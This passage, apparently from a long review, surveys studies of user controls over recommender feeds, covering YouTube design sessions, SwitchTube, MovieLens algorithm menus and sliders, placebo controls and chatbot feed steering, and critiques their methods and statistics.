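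Some intentions fell in between. One person wanted to browse programming videos without following just any recommendation. Another wanted a few videos while studying but not a long series of similar ones. For these situations, participants sketched designs with time reminders and limits on the number of recommendations.

Lukoff and colleagues connect this to older research on television, which distinguishes instrumental viewing (to find something out) from ritualised viewing (to pass the time). They think YouTube serves ritualised viewing well but instrumental viewing badly, because autoplay and endless recommendations draw people away from what they came for. The finding also supports the idea that viewers A and B in the worked example can be the same person on different visits, so any fixed setting will sometimes be wrong.

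Lukoff and colleagues suggest two ways round this. Users could manually switch between a focused and an exploratory version of the app. Alternatively, the app could predict the purpose of each visit, showing only a search bar when the user very probably wants something specific and a few recommendations when the purpose is unclear. They cite research in which people who liked adjusting their software preferred to make such changes by hand, while others preferred the system to make them. Prediction saves users effort, but it gives the decision back to the platform, and users have to trust the platform's guess. The team later built the manual version as an app called SwitchTube.

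Lukoff and colleagues also advise designers to decide when to recommend before what to recommend. YouTube's algorithm is good at picking, from millions of videos, the one a person is most likely to watch, but it does not account for whether the person would rather be doing something else. A recommender could show nothing at two in the morning, for example, or after the user has passed a daily limit of 30 minutes on entertainment. It could also follow a standing instruction to show three suggestions unless the user asks for more. They say they don't want Google to build an "algorithm for life" that chooses between another video, a term paper and sleep.

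Some survey responses support this advice. One person felt unable to stop watching one documentary after another, and another kept watching church videos at night. A toggle set to "educational" or "meaningful" would probably have selected these videos. Both users objected to how much they watched or when, not to the content, so a limit or a well-timed pause looks more useful for them than a new ranking objective.

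This evidence comes from a small group in one city. The researchers also asked throughout about control over time, which they acknowledge may have kept people from thinking about other things that matter to them, such as privacy.

### What people want to change about their viewing

A larger survey gives a better idea of how many users want more control. For the SwitchTube paper, Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 people in the United States who used YouTube at least once a month and owned an Android phone. The invitation mentioned only watching habits and preferences, to avoid attracting people who already wanted to cut down. Of the respondents, 40% said they were currently trying to take more control over how they spent time on YouTube, and another 8% planned to try within the next month. A further 45% had no such plans and already felt in control.

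The survey also asked what, if anything, people wanted to change about how they used YouTube. About 71% named something, including many who felt in control, and together they listed 817 goals. Of these goals, 37% were to spend less time on YouTube and 5% were to spend more. About 51% were about the kind of content, with 28% to watch more of something and 23% to watch less of something. Educational or useful videos were the most common thing people wanted more of, at about a third of those goals, followed by new or more varied videos. Videos they considered meaningless were the most common thing they wanted less of, ahead of advertisements.

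Lukoff and colleagues estimate that the timers and usage statistics built into phones address only about 40% of these goals. Caps and expand buttons also mainly target quantity. The larger group of goals seems to call for a change in the ranking, although people who want more educational videos are not quite asking for a toggle. They could also subscribe to different channels or search more, and the earlier respondents associated both features with control.

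How prominent recommendations look depends heavily on the question asked. In this survey, people described changes in their own habits, and recommendations made up 15% of the goals to watch less of something, or between 3% and 4% of all goals. In the earlier survey, people listed things about the app that affected their sense of control, and recommendations made up 27% of the responses that named a feature. Both figures are valid, but an advocate of redesigned feeds could make recommendations look like the main problem or a minor one by choosing which survey to cite.

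Wording matters even more in opinion polls. For *Forced Feed* (2026), the Cybersmile Foundation, a charity that campaigns on the issue, had Censuswide poll 2,000 people in the United Kingdom aged 16 and over in October 2025. Only 36% felt in control of their algorithm and the content they saw, and 65% agreed that they wished they had more control. The sample is large and nationally representative, but people were reacting to a ready-made statement that didn't mention drawbacks such as a shorter feed, an extra click or time spent in a settings menu, so a person could agree with it and still dislike every design in the mockups.

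### Choosing an algorithm by name

*Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam and Makhortykh, 2019) looked more closely at objective toggles, in four focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers aged 20 to 65. Participants saw a prototype news site with a list of recommended articles and three kinds of control. The first showed readers a summary of what they had read and let them adjust sliders for topics. The second let them choose the algorithm that produced the recommendations, and the third let them filter and reorder the finished list.

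The menu of algorithms had six options. Three used standard methods: one recommended what similar readers had read, one matched articles to the user's own reading history, and one was random. The other three were presented as characters. The Explorer, described as offering news from unexplored territory, favoured articles popular with readers unlike the user. The Diplomat, described as offering news from the other ideological side, alternated between articles popular with similar and dissimilar readers. The Wizard, described as offering surprises, put the articles in random order.

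Participants enjoyed choosing an algorithm and liked that a single click changed the whole list. Some preferred the characters to the technical options because they could understand "surprise me" without knowing how the system worked. Others found the characters vague because the descriptions gave no sense of how the system worked. Technical skill did not fully explain this split, since one technician who understood the standard methods still found the characters more interesting.

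Participants' questions show how much they relied on the names. One hoped the Wizard would find an excellent review of a political film because it would know they were interested in politics, but the Wizard only shuffled the list, as the random option did. Another asked how the Diplomat could know their political leaning. It couldn't, because it used only counts of readers with similar and dissimilar reading histories. The articles were placeholder text, so participants never saw whether any option found them something better to read. Their enthusiasm is evidence that people like the idea of choosing an objective, but it provides very little evidence about these particular rankings.

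The topic sliders also appealed to people, especially when shown next to a record of what they had read. One participant liked comparing their actual reading with a goal, such as reading more about art, and being able to act on the difference. The filter for the finished list was the least popular control. Several participants said it gave them no real control, because the algorithm had already chosen the articles and they could only change the order. A toggle that rearranges a list chosen for engagement may disappoint users in the same way.

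Participants did not expect to use these controls often. Two said they would choose an algorithm when they sat down to read at the weekend, but not every day. Another said having to open a menu each time would be one click too far. This is a problem for any design that relies on people to switch objectives whenever their purpose changes, including on weekdays. A few participants distrusted the controls. One thought they would create an illusion of influence while the company kept collecting data to sell advertising.

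Harambam and Makhortykh recruited participants through a university panel and a media company's reader panel, and they note that some had strong feelings about the subject. They wanted to collect a range of opinions, not to measure how common each one was. The study therefore gives designers good reason to expect certain objections, but it doesn't show that most readers want a Diplomat.

### High ratings for controls that did not work

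In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mockup styled after TikTok, with buttons and sliders that moved but weren't connected to a recommender. The team called it a "provotype", a prototype meant to provoke discussion. Participants rated the controls very highly.

It had many controls. Users could decide how much their searches, clicks, demographic details and friends' activity counted towards recommendations, and whether recent behaviour should count for more than old behaviour. An "Adventure" slider ran from a fully personalised feed to a random one. A "Disruption" setting controlled how many posts challenged the user's habits or beliefs, from one in fifty to all of them. "Personal Modes" let users save a group of settings under a name, and included ready-made modes for focusing and relaxing. Users could change modes from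 the feed.

When the researchers asked participants which one feature they would keep, Adventure and Personal Modes received seven votes each. Twelve participants liked that modes let them adapt the feed to a mood or task without adjusting every setting, and seven thought ready-made modes were an easier place to start than building their own. The appeal of modes fits the finding, from a study with a different app and different drawings, that people want different things from different visits.

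Scheduling was less popular. The mockup let users set aside particular hours for Adventure or Disruption, but five participants rejected fixed times and preferred a quick switch in the feed. One explained that most people open these apps at random moments. However, a quick switch would do little to hold users to a choice they had made in advance.

Before the session, the 19 participants rated their control over the recommenders they normally used at an average of 2.77 out of 5. After exploring the mockup, they rated control at 4.51. Ratings of transparency rose from 2.95 to 4.63. Both increases are large and statistically significant, which requires very consistent responses in a sample this small.

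The increase of 1.74 points is best read as the amount of control people expected the features to give them. Participants based their first rating on years of using real apps, and their second on a guided tour of an imaginary one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people were judging from short-term, imagined interaction. Participants had also discussed their low ratings of existing systems with the researchers at the start of the session, and might reasonably have guessed what the team hoped to find.

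Some comments point to a risk in that expectation. Two participants said that knowing the options existed made them trust the platform more, even if they never used them or were unsure what the options did. Another noticed that having so many settings to adjust made her think less about whether the company was selling her data. A platform could produce both reactions with placebo controls. Other participants said their trust would depend on how well the system worked in practice.

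The sample was also skewed in the design's favour. Participants came through personal referrals. Twelve were students and seven were professionals, mostly in technology, research or design. Nine had some academic or professional experience with subjects such as user agency and privacy. People like this are good at criticising an interface and probably more willing than most to learn one with a dozen controls, but even they worried that this one might be too complicated.

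### Preferences without behaviour

Lukoff and colleagues, Harambam and Makhortykh, and Wu and colleagues all collected reactions to designs that participants had not used in daily life. A person can sincerely prefer the home screen without recommendations in a design session and still miss the recommendations that evening. Lukoff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name present bias as a reason to expect different behaviour in real use. Harambam and Makhortykh express a similar reservation because they demonstrated a dummy interface.

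A design that users prefer can still have bad effects, so better measurement of preferences would not settle everything. Lukoff and colleagues give the example of radicalising political videos, which can make viewers feel that they have uncovered a hidden conspiracy. Supporting that feeling of agency would be dangerous, they argue, and people other than users also have a stake in what YouTube shows.

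In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) recorded both what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted in a news feed and how they behaved in one. Each person had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to what they would want in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they had not engaged with the high-quality sources any more in the mock feed.

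The sample can illustrate a gap between stated wishes and behaviour but cannot show how common or how large it is, because Kim and colleagues selected people who showed the gap and excluded the four who did not. They took its existence as established and wanted to know how users explain it. Their test for the gap was also fairly easy to meet. Someone qualified by engaging with a low-quality post and then giving that kind of content one coin or none, and spreading the ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would leave most posts with one.

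In interviews, the same 20 people arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as much political variety as a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement. Their feeds resembled that ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They said they found their own versions more satisfying. But they had built these feeds for someone else, partly because the researchers wanted to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers about themselves, and they compared them side by side on a screen. They didn't try the feeds in everyday use, such as on a phone at the end of a long day, when they might have missed the less trustworthy posts more.

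## Controlled studies of letting users steer the ranking

Several research teams have built recommenders with working controls and recorded what people did with them. Two of these studies ran on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation website at the University of Minnesota.

### Choosing an algorithm on MovieLens

MovieLens users rate films they have seen, and the site predicts how they would rate others. In November 2014 the researchers who run it added a menu that let users choose among four prediction algorithms. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) followed 3,005 existing users until the end of March 2015. Each user started on an algorithm picked at random from three of the four and saw a short notice about the menu.

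The algorithms were named after role-playing characters. The Peasant used average ratings and barely personalised its lists. The Warrior recommended films similar to ones the user had rated highly, with similarity based on how other people had rated them. The Wizard used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste (here 50) from everyone's ratings and scores each film by how well it fits the user's position on them. The Bard relied on the user's choice among groups of films, and nobody started on it. The menu described both the Warrior and the Wizard as "based on ratings", so users could tell them apart only by their results.

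A quarter of the users, 748 people, switched algorithms at least once. Of these, 539 (18% of everyone in the study) settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with. The Wizard was the most common final choice among switchers, and the Warrior was a close second.

One user made 7,296 of the 11,423 recorded switches, so the average is misleading. The median switcher changed algorithm three times, starting within ten minutes of first using the new site and finishing within 18 hours. Most people tried two or three options and then stopped switching. Participants in the Seattle design sessions wanted different things on different visits, which would suggest that people keep switching.

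Users had little reason to keep switching, though. All four algorithms predicted the user's ratings, and every list combined the predicted rating and the film's recent popularity, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. Users could change how the site estimated their taste, but not the ranking objective. They might have used the menu more regularly if it had offered one option for relaxing and another for looking things up.

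Seventy-five percent of users kept the algorithm they were randomly assigned. For those who switched, the starting algorithm had no measurable effect on which one they settled on. But users who started on the Peasant were the most likely to try another, which suggests that users look for a control only when the default is bad.

Among users whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, 83% of switchers signed in again a week or more after joining the study, compared with 55% of the others. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that this difference may only mean that keen users are more likely to try new features. They recorded what users chose but did not survey them about their satisfaction or sense of control.

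The best argument for letting users choose from a menu of algorithms is that the researchers could not predict which one a user would choose, and a platform may not be able to either. The three main algorithms produced quite different lists, with an average of 54 different films out of a possible 72. Yet the accuracy, variety and popularity of those lists did not help to predict a user's final choice, and neither did the age of the account or the number of films the user had rated.

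The researchers also compared these choices with an earlier experiment in which users reviewed a single list of ten films. Those users had no measurable preference between the methods behind the Warrior and the Wizard, but among people who had months to try both, more chose the Wizard. Most of the other studies of ranking controls rely on short sessions, which may miss such preferences.

### A slider for more variety

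For *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), Sun, Akella and colleagues first interviewed 17 active MovieLens users. Twelve of the 16 who answered the question had at some point found their recommendations too narrow, though most of those with a clear opinion did not mind much. When the researchers described possible new features, almost half the group liked the idea of a row of broader recommendations on the home page, and a slider for adjusting the breadth was also popular.

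The team built both and tested them for six weeks in late 2022 on 1,859 active users. About a third kept the existing site, a third got the broad row, and a third got a row with a five-level slider. To control breadth, the researchers sorted the films into 24 clusters using 1,128 descriptive tags. The lowest slider level drew on five closely related clusters, and each step up added about five more. At the highest level, each of the first three pages showed 24 films, one from every cluster.

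People hardly used the slider. Those whose past ratings covered a wide variety of films moved it 0.93 times on average during the experiment, and those with narrower tastes moved it 0.67 times. Afterwards, 219 people across the three groups answered a survey that included a 1-to-5 rating of their satisfaction with the changes.

| Version of the site | Users with varied tastes | Users with narrower tastes |
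|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| Broad row | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| Row with slider | 3.61 | 3.32 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that people would rather receive varied recommendations than adjust a slider to get them. In their statistical model, which controlled for respondents' other answers, having the slider roughly halved the odds of a higher satisfaction rating compared with the broad row alone. But the raw differences are tiny, at 0.05 and 0.11 points.

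Another explanation is that the two groups saw different films. The broad row always used the highest level of variety, while the slider went back to level three each time a user logged in. Since so few people moved it, most of the slider group probably saw less variety than the group without a slider. Starting the row and the slider at the same level would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of control.

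The behavioural results are mixed. Among users with narrower tastes, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 times for those with the unchanged site. Among users with varied tastes, the slider group added fewer films to their wishlists per visit (0.69 compared with 1.03). But the paper covers seven such measures across three versions of the site, two kinds of user and two periods, which makes 84 possible comparisons. About four of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance, and the paper reports eight that did. Some are probably real effects, but it is hard to say which.

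### A toggle between personal taste and variety

A newer system comes closer to letting users choose the ranking objective. In *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026), 22 participants in six countries used a recommender covering 8,807 titles for 53 days. They could switch at any time between a list based only on their tastes and one in which 60% of the items were chosen to add genre variety. To protect privacy, the system trained on each person's device and shared only model updates, with random noise added.

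Participants clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.1% in the varied mode. They made 248 changes to their settings and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have the choice, and that control increases trust.

The data do not support either conclusion very well. A click rate measures how often people clicked while using a mode, not which mode they preferred, and the count of settings changes doesn't measure how often they used the toggle. The paper gives no significance test for the difference in clicks. Even if the 1,867 recommendations had been split evenly between the modes and every click had been independent, the difference of 3.3 percentage points would be only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

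Nobody used a version without the toggle, so the satisfaction score has no baseline, and the researchers report no measure of agency or trust. The study shows that a small group of volunteers could use such a system for several weeks. But clicks are a poor way to judge a control meant to let people ask for something other than what they are most likely to click.

### Ranking for what people wish they chose

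In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by measuring clicks separately from people's own judgements. They built recommenders that made suggestions in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or their ideal ones, meaning what they would ideally like to choose. The man who asks for documentaries but watches sitcoms would get sitcoms if the ranking used his actual preferences and documentaries if it used his ideal ones.

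The experiment had 6,488 participants, far more than most studies in this area. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. People clicked somewhat less when recommendations followed their ideal preferences, but they were more likely to feel better off and to feel their time was well spent, and they were willing to pay more for the service.

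These results fit the theory that what users engage with can differ from what they value on reflection. A company that tested the two rankings by counting clicks would have kept the one that left people feeling worse off. The finding on payment gives a subscription service some reason to choose the other ranking, but it is less of a reason for a platform funded by advertising.

The researchers chose the ranking objective for the users, though, so the experiment is evidence of what one setting of a toggle could do, but it didn't test giving users the choice. It can't show how many people would select the ideal setting or how long they would keep it on late at night. The main benefits were also self-reported. Someone who has said they want to see more serious material may rate a session well because it matched that wish, even if they got little out of it. And people who find a service worthwhile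 in an experiment might still leave it for a more tempting app at home.

### Explanations, previews and effort

Platforms often respond to complaints about their recommenders by explaining how the systems work. Some of the researchers behind the TikTok-style mockup had earlier tested whether this helps. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 161 people to versions of a system with different amounts of transparency and control. The controls covered the data the system collected and how closely it tailored content to the user.

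Transparency alone did not give people a sense of agency, and may even have left them feeling less powerful than people who saw only the recommendations. Transparency combined with controls significantly increased their sense of agency, especially when the controls directly affected what they saw. This may be because an explanation draws attention to what the system is doing, which is unwelcome if the user can't change it. Poirier, Sénécal and Léger (2025), in *Information Transparency and AI Recommender System*, likewise found that transparency alone, before people receive a recommendation, can backfire.

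After their later mockup study, Wu and colleagues listed clear links between actions and outcomes among the things that make a recommender feel less prescriptive. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues had tested one way to provide such a link in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (2020). They built a news site with 684 articles from the blog Lifehacker, a panel of four recommendations and a "like" button on each article. Participants had five minutes to collect reading for a flight without internet access.

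The site responded to likes in one of four ways. Some people could hover over the button to preview how the panel would change before deciding whether to click. For others, the panel changed immediately after each like, after every third like, or never. Some versions also highlighted which recommendations were new and which were about to disappear.

Eleven employees of a large technology company tried several versions in a lab, and eight liked the preview best. They said they normally worried that clicking "like" might steer their recommendations in a direction they could not undo. One avoided liking hip hop songs so as not to be classified as a hip hop fan. Nine of the eleven liked the delayed version least.

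Another 567 people each used one version online. After hovering over the button for at least a second, those with previews were less likely to click it, but when they did click, they were more likely to open or save something from the panel. They seem to have used the preview to check what a click would do, and clicked only if they liked the result. The evidence that previews increased people's sense of control comes from comments by the eleven lab participants, because the online results concern behaviour.

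Participants used the like button most in the delayed version, although they liked that version least. They gave an average of 7.5 or 8.5 likes, depending on the version, when the panel changed only after every third like, and about 4.8 or fewer when it changed immediately or never. One lab participant explained, "I was trying to get my recommendations to change." People whose button had no effect pressed it about as often as people whose button worked immediately. Heavy use of a control can therefore be a sign of frustration, and millions of clicks on a platform's feedback buttons would not show that the buttons have any effect.

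Controls also take effort. Two of the eleven lab participants found the previews distracting or said they required too much focus, and another did not have the time or memory to follow every change. In 2017, Yucheng Jin, Bruno Cardoso and Katrien Verbert studied how different levels of control in a music recommender affected cognitive load (the mental effort of using the system) and people's acceptance of its recommendations. Schnabel and colleagues cite that work as evidence that control makes people more satisfied with a recommender's suggestions. Effort and satisfaction can rise together, so a good rating after one session is weak evidence that people will keep making the effort. Most MovieLens users, who had not been asked to explore the slider, did not explore it.

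### Controls that do nothing

In most of these studies, the people rating a recommender could see that it offered them a control, so a placebo effect may have raised their ratings.

Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, tested a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were. The slider worked for some people, and for others it put posts in the feed at random. Across an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not behave as people expected, they often blamed themselves.

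*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 people from a panel representing US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, and some had a fake one that showed a random portion of the feed. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads, or had no control and saw posts in either chronological or random order.

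The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two of these groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter accounts also found little difference. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the slider in the 2018 study may have had a real benefit because that feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider let people see more posts, while people in the new experiment could keep scrolling.

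The average effect was small partly because only about 30% of people with a slider used it. Among those who did, the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. The swap button and the random order made no practical difference, so neither clicking something nor seeing an unusual mix of posts seems to explain the effect. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people expected the slider to improve the feed. But they did not measure expectations, and because people chose whether to use the slider, users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

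Hsu and colleagues' result suggests that the placebo effect is small, at least over one minute. But people who used the working slider did not feel more in control than people who used the fake one, so the ratings of control could not show whether a slider worked. The estimated increase in those ratings was slightly larger for the fake slider, although the estimates were too uncertain to rank the two.

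The survey questions may be part of the problem. Hsu and colleagues measured felt control by asking whether people agreed that "I felt in control" and disagreed that forces they couldn't control had produced the feed. Answers to these two questions had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together, compared with 0.66 for the two questions about satisfaction. In the follow-up, people who had a slider but never used it still reported more control than people without one, but they did not enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that some people took "control" to mean being able to change the feed, while others took it to mean actually changing it.

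In a workshop paper on placebo effects in user studies, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2024) describe placebo-controlled studies, which compare a working feature with one that looks the same but does nothing. This is a better test than the usual comparison with a baseline that lacks the feature, where a placebo effect could explain why people prefer the new feature.

In a hypothetical study, people rate their sense of agency at 3.0 out of 5 with no control, 3.6 with a fake control and 4.0 with a real one. Without the fake-control group, researchers would attribute the full one-point increase to what the real control does, although its function added only 0.4.

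The 161-person experiment compared different amounts of transparency and control, so participants' expectations could account for some of the increase in agency. Expectations are a less plausible explanation for the finding on transparency alone, because those participants had nothing to adjust and may have felt worse. They are also less of a concern in the MovieLens studies, because those recorded behaviour. Sun and colleagues also told the group with the unchanged site that its recommendations might be different, so that everyone expected something new.

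### Steering a feed in words

Language models let users describe what they want instead of looking for the right slider. *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm* describes TKGPT, a chatbot that reorders the videos on TikTok's For You page in response to requests. It scores videos by matching them with keywords. Its designers present it as a way to increase people's sense of agency, and they used interviews and a survey to study how people interacted with it. Those methods can show how people try to steer a feed, but not how much of any increase in their sense of agency came from the chatbot actually working.

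A chatbot also depends on people being able to say what they want. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 found their feeds repetitive at times, and nine described wanting something different without being able to say what. One would open the search box, stare at it and give up.

Xie and Qi, who work at Xiaohongshu, therefore built an assistant that starts the conversation. After the user scrolls past about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, the assistant describes the feed, for instance as 75% food and fashion, and mentions other subjects the user has paused on. It then offers three or four options, such as more travel or a complete surprise, and asks at most one further question. The feed changes gradually, as each refresh replaces 20% to 30% of the posts with new material.

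The researchers tested it on 28 people aged 19 to 34, using feeds in which two or three categories made up about 80% of the posts. Everyone explored a plain feed for 15 minutes and a feed with search for another 15. Half then used the new assistant, and the other half used a chat panel with the same language model that opened with "How can I help you?" and responded only when the user typed something.

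| Measure | Plain feed | Search | Chat panel | New assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories browsed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds until the first post from a rare category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
| Perceived effort (1 to 7) | – | – | 4.52 | 2.74 |
| Sense of agency (1 to 7) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.43 |
| Perceived control (1 to 7) | – | – | 4.89 | 5.14 |

The chat panel did no better than search at helping people explore. Seven of the 14 people who had it opened it in the first five minutes. Of the other seven, four said they didn't know what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. People with the new assistant mostly clicked on its options, and more than half of them typed nothing. This is evidence that a text box is not enough to give people control of a feed, although the group was small and the sessions were short.

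The comparison favored the assistant in some ways. The researchers deliberately made the feeds repetitive, and their instructions invited people to use the tools if the content felt repetitive. The assistant also added posts from new categories to the feed, so the finding that people browsed more categories partly reflects what it showed them. It differed from the chat panel in several ways, including its summary of the feed, ready-made options and gradual changes, and any of these could explain the results.

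People felt more agency with the assistant, but their ratings of control were not significantly different. Xie and Qi conclude from the control ratings that letting the AI speak first did not reduce control. With 14 people in each group, the study can't establish that. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a drop of about half a point in the control ratings to a rise of about one point.

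The gap between the two scales may come from their wording. One of the three agency questions was whether people understood why the system recommended what it did. An assistant that opens by describing the user's feed should score well on that question even if it gives the user no more influence than the chat panel. The control questions were about whether people could change direction at any time and whether the final mix of posts reflected their intentions. Xie and Qi report only the average for each scale, so the higher agency score could come from better understanding, more influence or both.

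It is also unclear how much the user is steering when the assistant suggests the directions. One participant hadn't noticed that they were pausing on outdoor posts until the assistant pointed it out, and then decided they wanted to see hiking and camping. The assistant based this suggestion on pauses, the same kind of signal that engagement-driven feeds use. Unlike an ordinary feed, it let the participant accept or refuse the suggestion, but a 15-minute session can't show whether they would still want the hiking posts a week later.

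## Field trials of rebuilt YouTube and Twitter apps

A session of a few minutes is too short for people to tire of a control or find that they don't want it late in the evening. Trials that last several weeks can detect this, but researchers have run few of them on phones. *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem* (2022) attributes the shortage to the difficulty of changing mobile apps from outside. Two teams with overlapping members, most of them at the University of Washington, avoided this problem by building their own apps. One app showed real YouTube videos and the other showed real Twitter posts, both in interfaces the researchers controlled.

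### Three versions of a YouTube app

People often open an app for one purpose and end up doing something else. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, one participant described meaning to look up something important and getting caught by the short videos on the opening screen. Lukoff and colleagues designed their YouTube app, SwitchTube, to address this problem. They first planned versions with low, medium and high control, hoping to find a level that suited people in general. But participants in their design sessions asked for more control on some visits than on others, so the team built two interfaces and a third version that lets users switch between them.

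| Version | Home page | Search | While a video plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | An endless list of popular videos | The user's query with the word "viral" added | Related videos appear underneath, and the next one starts by itself |
| Focus | A search bar, with recommendations off by default | YouTube's standard results | No related videos and no autoplay |
| Switch | The user toggles between Explore and Focus | As in the chosen mode | As in the chosen mode |

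Users of Focus can turn recommendations on one category at a time. This resembles click-to-expand, except that the list starts with no suggestions.

The team designed Explore to distract people from whatever they had come for, so the app secretly added a word to their searches. Any irrelevant word would have made the results worse, but the researchers also wanted the results to be tempting. They tried "funny", "entertaining" and "creative" before choosing "viral".

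The researchers recruited 46 people from their earlier survey of 606 YouTube users. Everyone they invited was already trying to take more control of their time on YouTube, or planned to start within a month. By their own estimates, the participants spent a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's mobile app. Each person used Explore and Focus for a week each, in an order that varied between people, and then Switch for a third week. They had to open the app on at least three days each week, for at least 30 minutes in total, or leave the study.

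The researchers collected ratings by experience sampling, which means asking short questions during or just after real use. When someone left the app after at least 30 seconds, it showed questions about how much in control they had felt, how satisfied they were, and how much the session had conflicted with or supported their personal goals. The questions appeared at most once an hour and disappeared after a minute.

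### Higher ratings without less viewing

The table gives medians for the 46 participants. The ratings run from 1 to 7, and the other figures cover one week.

| Measure | Switch | Focus | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Satisfaction | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Goal alignment | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Minutes in the app | 107 | 145 | 117 |
| Videos started | 11 | 11 | 16.5 |
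| Searches | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Share of time with no video playing | 38% | 46% | 49% |

Switch and Focus both scored significantly higher than Explore on satisfaction, agency and goal alignment. Switch scored significantly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. The differences between them on agency (p = 0.059) and goal alignment (p = 0.085) were not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

Lukoff and colleagues describe the difference in agency between Focus and Explore as significant, but their paper gives a p-value of 0.14, which would not be significant. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.014. The reported test statistic, Z = 2.71, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, and their correction for multiple comparisons doubles it. Lukoff gives 0.014 for the same test in his thesis. The copy of the paper posted online in October 2026 still has 0.14.

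The evidence for Switch over Focus is weaker than the medians suggest. The p-values show that the team corrected for the three comparisons within each rating, but not for having three ratings. Correcting for both would raise the p-value for satisfaction from 0.037 to about 0.11. All three medians favour Switch, so the toggle may well have helped, but 46 people are too few to be sure.

The researchers had registered a prediction that Explore would satisfy people more than Focus, because they expected recommendations to give short-term pleasure even when they worked against long-term goals. Participants instead found Focus more satisfying.

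Median time in Focus was 28 minutes a week higher than in Explore, though the team had also expected people to spend less time there because it had so little to scroll through. People started fewer videos in Focus but spent longer on each, at a median of 10.6 minutes compared with 6.6. The median participant watched six videos from the home page and two from searches in Explore, compared with one from the home page and 7.5 from searches in Focus. One person using Focus played a 15-minute yoga video and then another much like it. In Explore, the same person went from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking challenge to a hip-hop music video.

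Lukoff and colleagues did not test the differences in time for significance, and use varied widely, with one participant spending twelve and a half hours in Switch in a week. These results are not enough to conclude that a search-first home page makes people watch more, but they are evidence against the assumption that removing recommendations and autoplay must reduce viewing.

### Why people used the toggle

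Almost everyone used SwitchTube's toggle, with a median of 8.5 switches in the week. MovieLens users moved their variety slider less than once on average in six weeks. SwitchTube's users had better reasons to use their toggle, because it changed the whole app at once and they had all said that they wanted more control.

The researchers identified four reasons for switching from the final survey and interviews with 16 participants, including curiosity and a wish for something new. Some people switched back and forth when they first got the toggle to see how the modes differed. This probably inflated the number of switches, since the curiosity would wear off. Others mostly stayed in Focus but sometimes opened Explore to find something new, and one discovered a song by The Weeknd that way.

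People also chose a mode to suit each visit. One said they would use Focus to search for something like "flat tire" and Explore for entertainment. Another was looking with their family for videos about new versions of Monopoly, but found searching too much effort late at night and was happy to scroll until something interesting came up.

The fourth reason, which the researchers had not expected, was that people would search in Focus, watch the video they had come for, and then turn on Explore to see related ones. A participant who did this with a cake-decorating video saw more cake-decorating videos, because the recommendations were based on a subject they had chosen. An ordinary video app shows suggestions when it is opened, before the user has said what they want.

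### A commitment that takes one tap to undo

Lukoff and colleagues call the Switch version an "adaptable commitment interface", one that lets users move between interfaces with different amounts of temptation. They acknowledge that this sounds like a paradox. A commitment device normally works by penalizing people for abandoning a plan or making it harder to do so, but users of the Switch version could change interfaces with a single tap.

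Findings on stricter tools explain why the researchers tried a toggle. Strong restrictions reduce screen time more than weak ones, but they also frustrate people, who then abandon the tool. Users of HabitLab, a research tool with many kinds of restriction, tended to start with difficult ones and move to easier ones, though they still expected to go back. A toggle restricts people less, so they have less reason to resist it.

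Lukoff and colleagues suggest that Focus succeeded because it kept temptations off the screen. They cite psychological research suggesting that people with good self-control are skilled at avoiding temptation, but not especially good at resisting it once they meet it. One participant said using Focus had shown them how much of their continued viewing came from autoplay.

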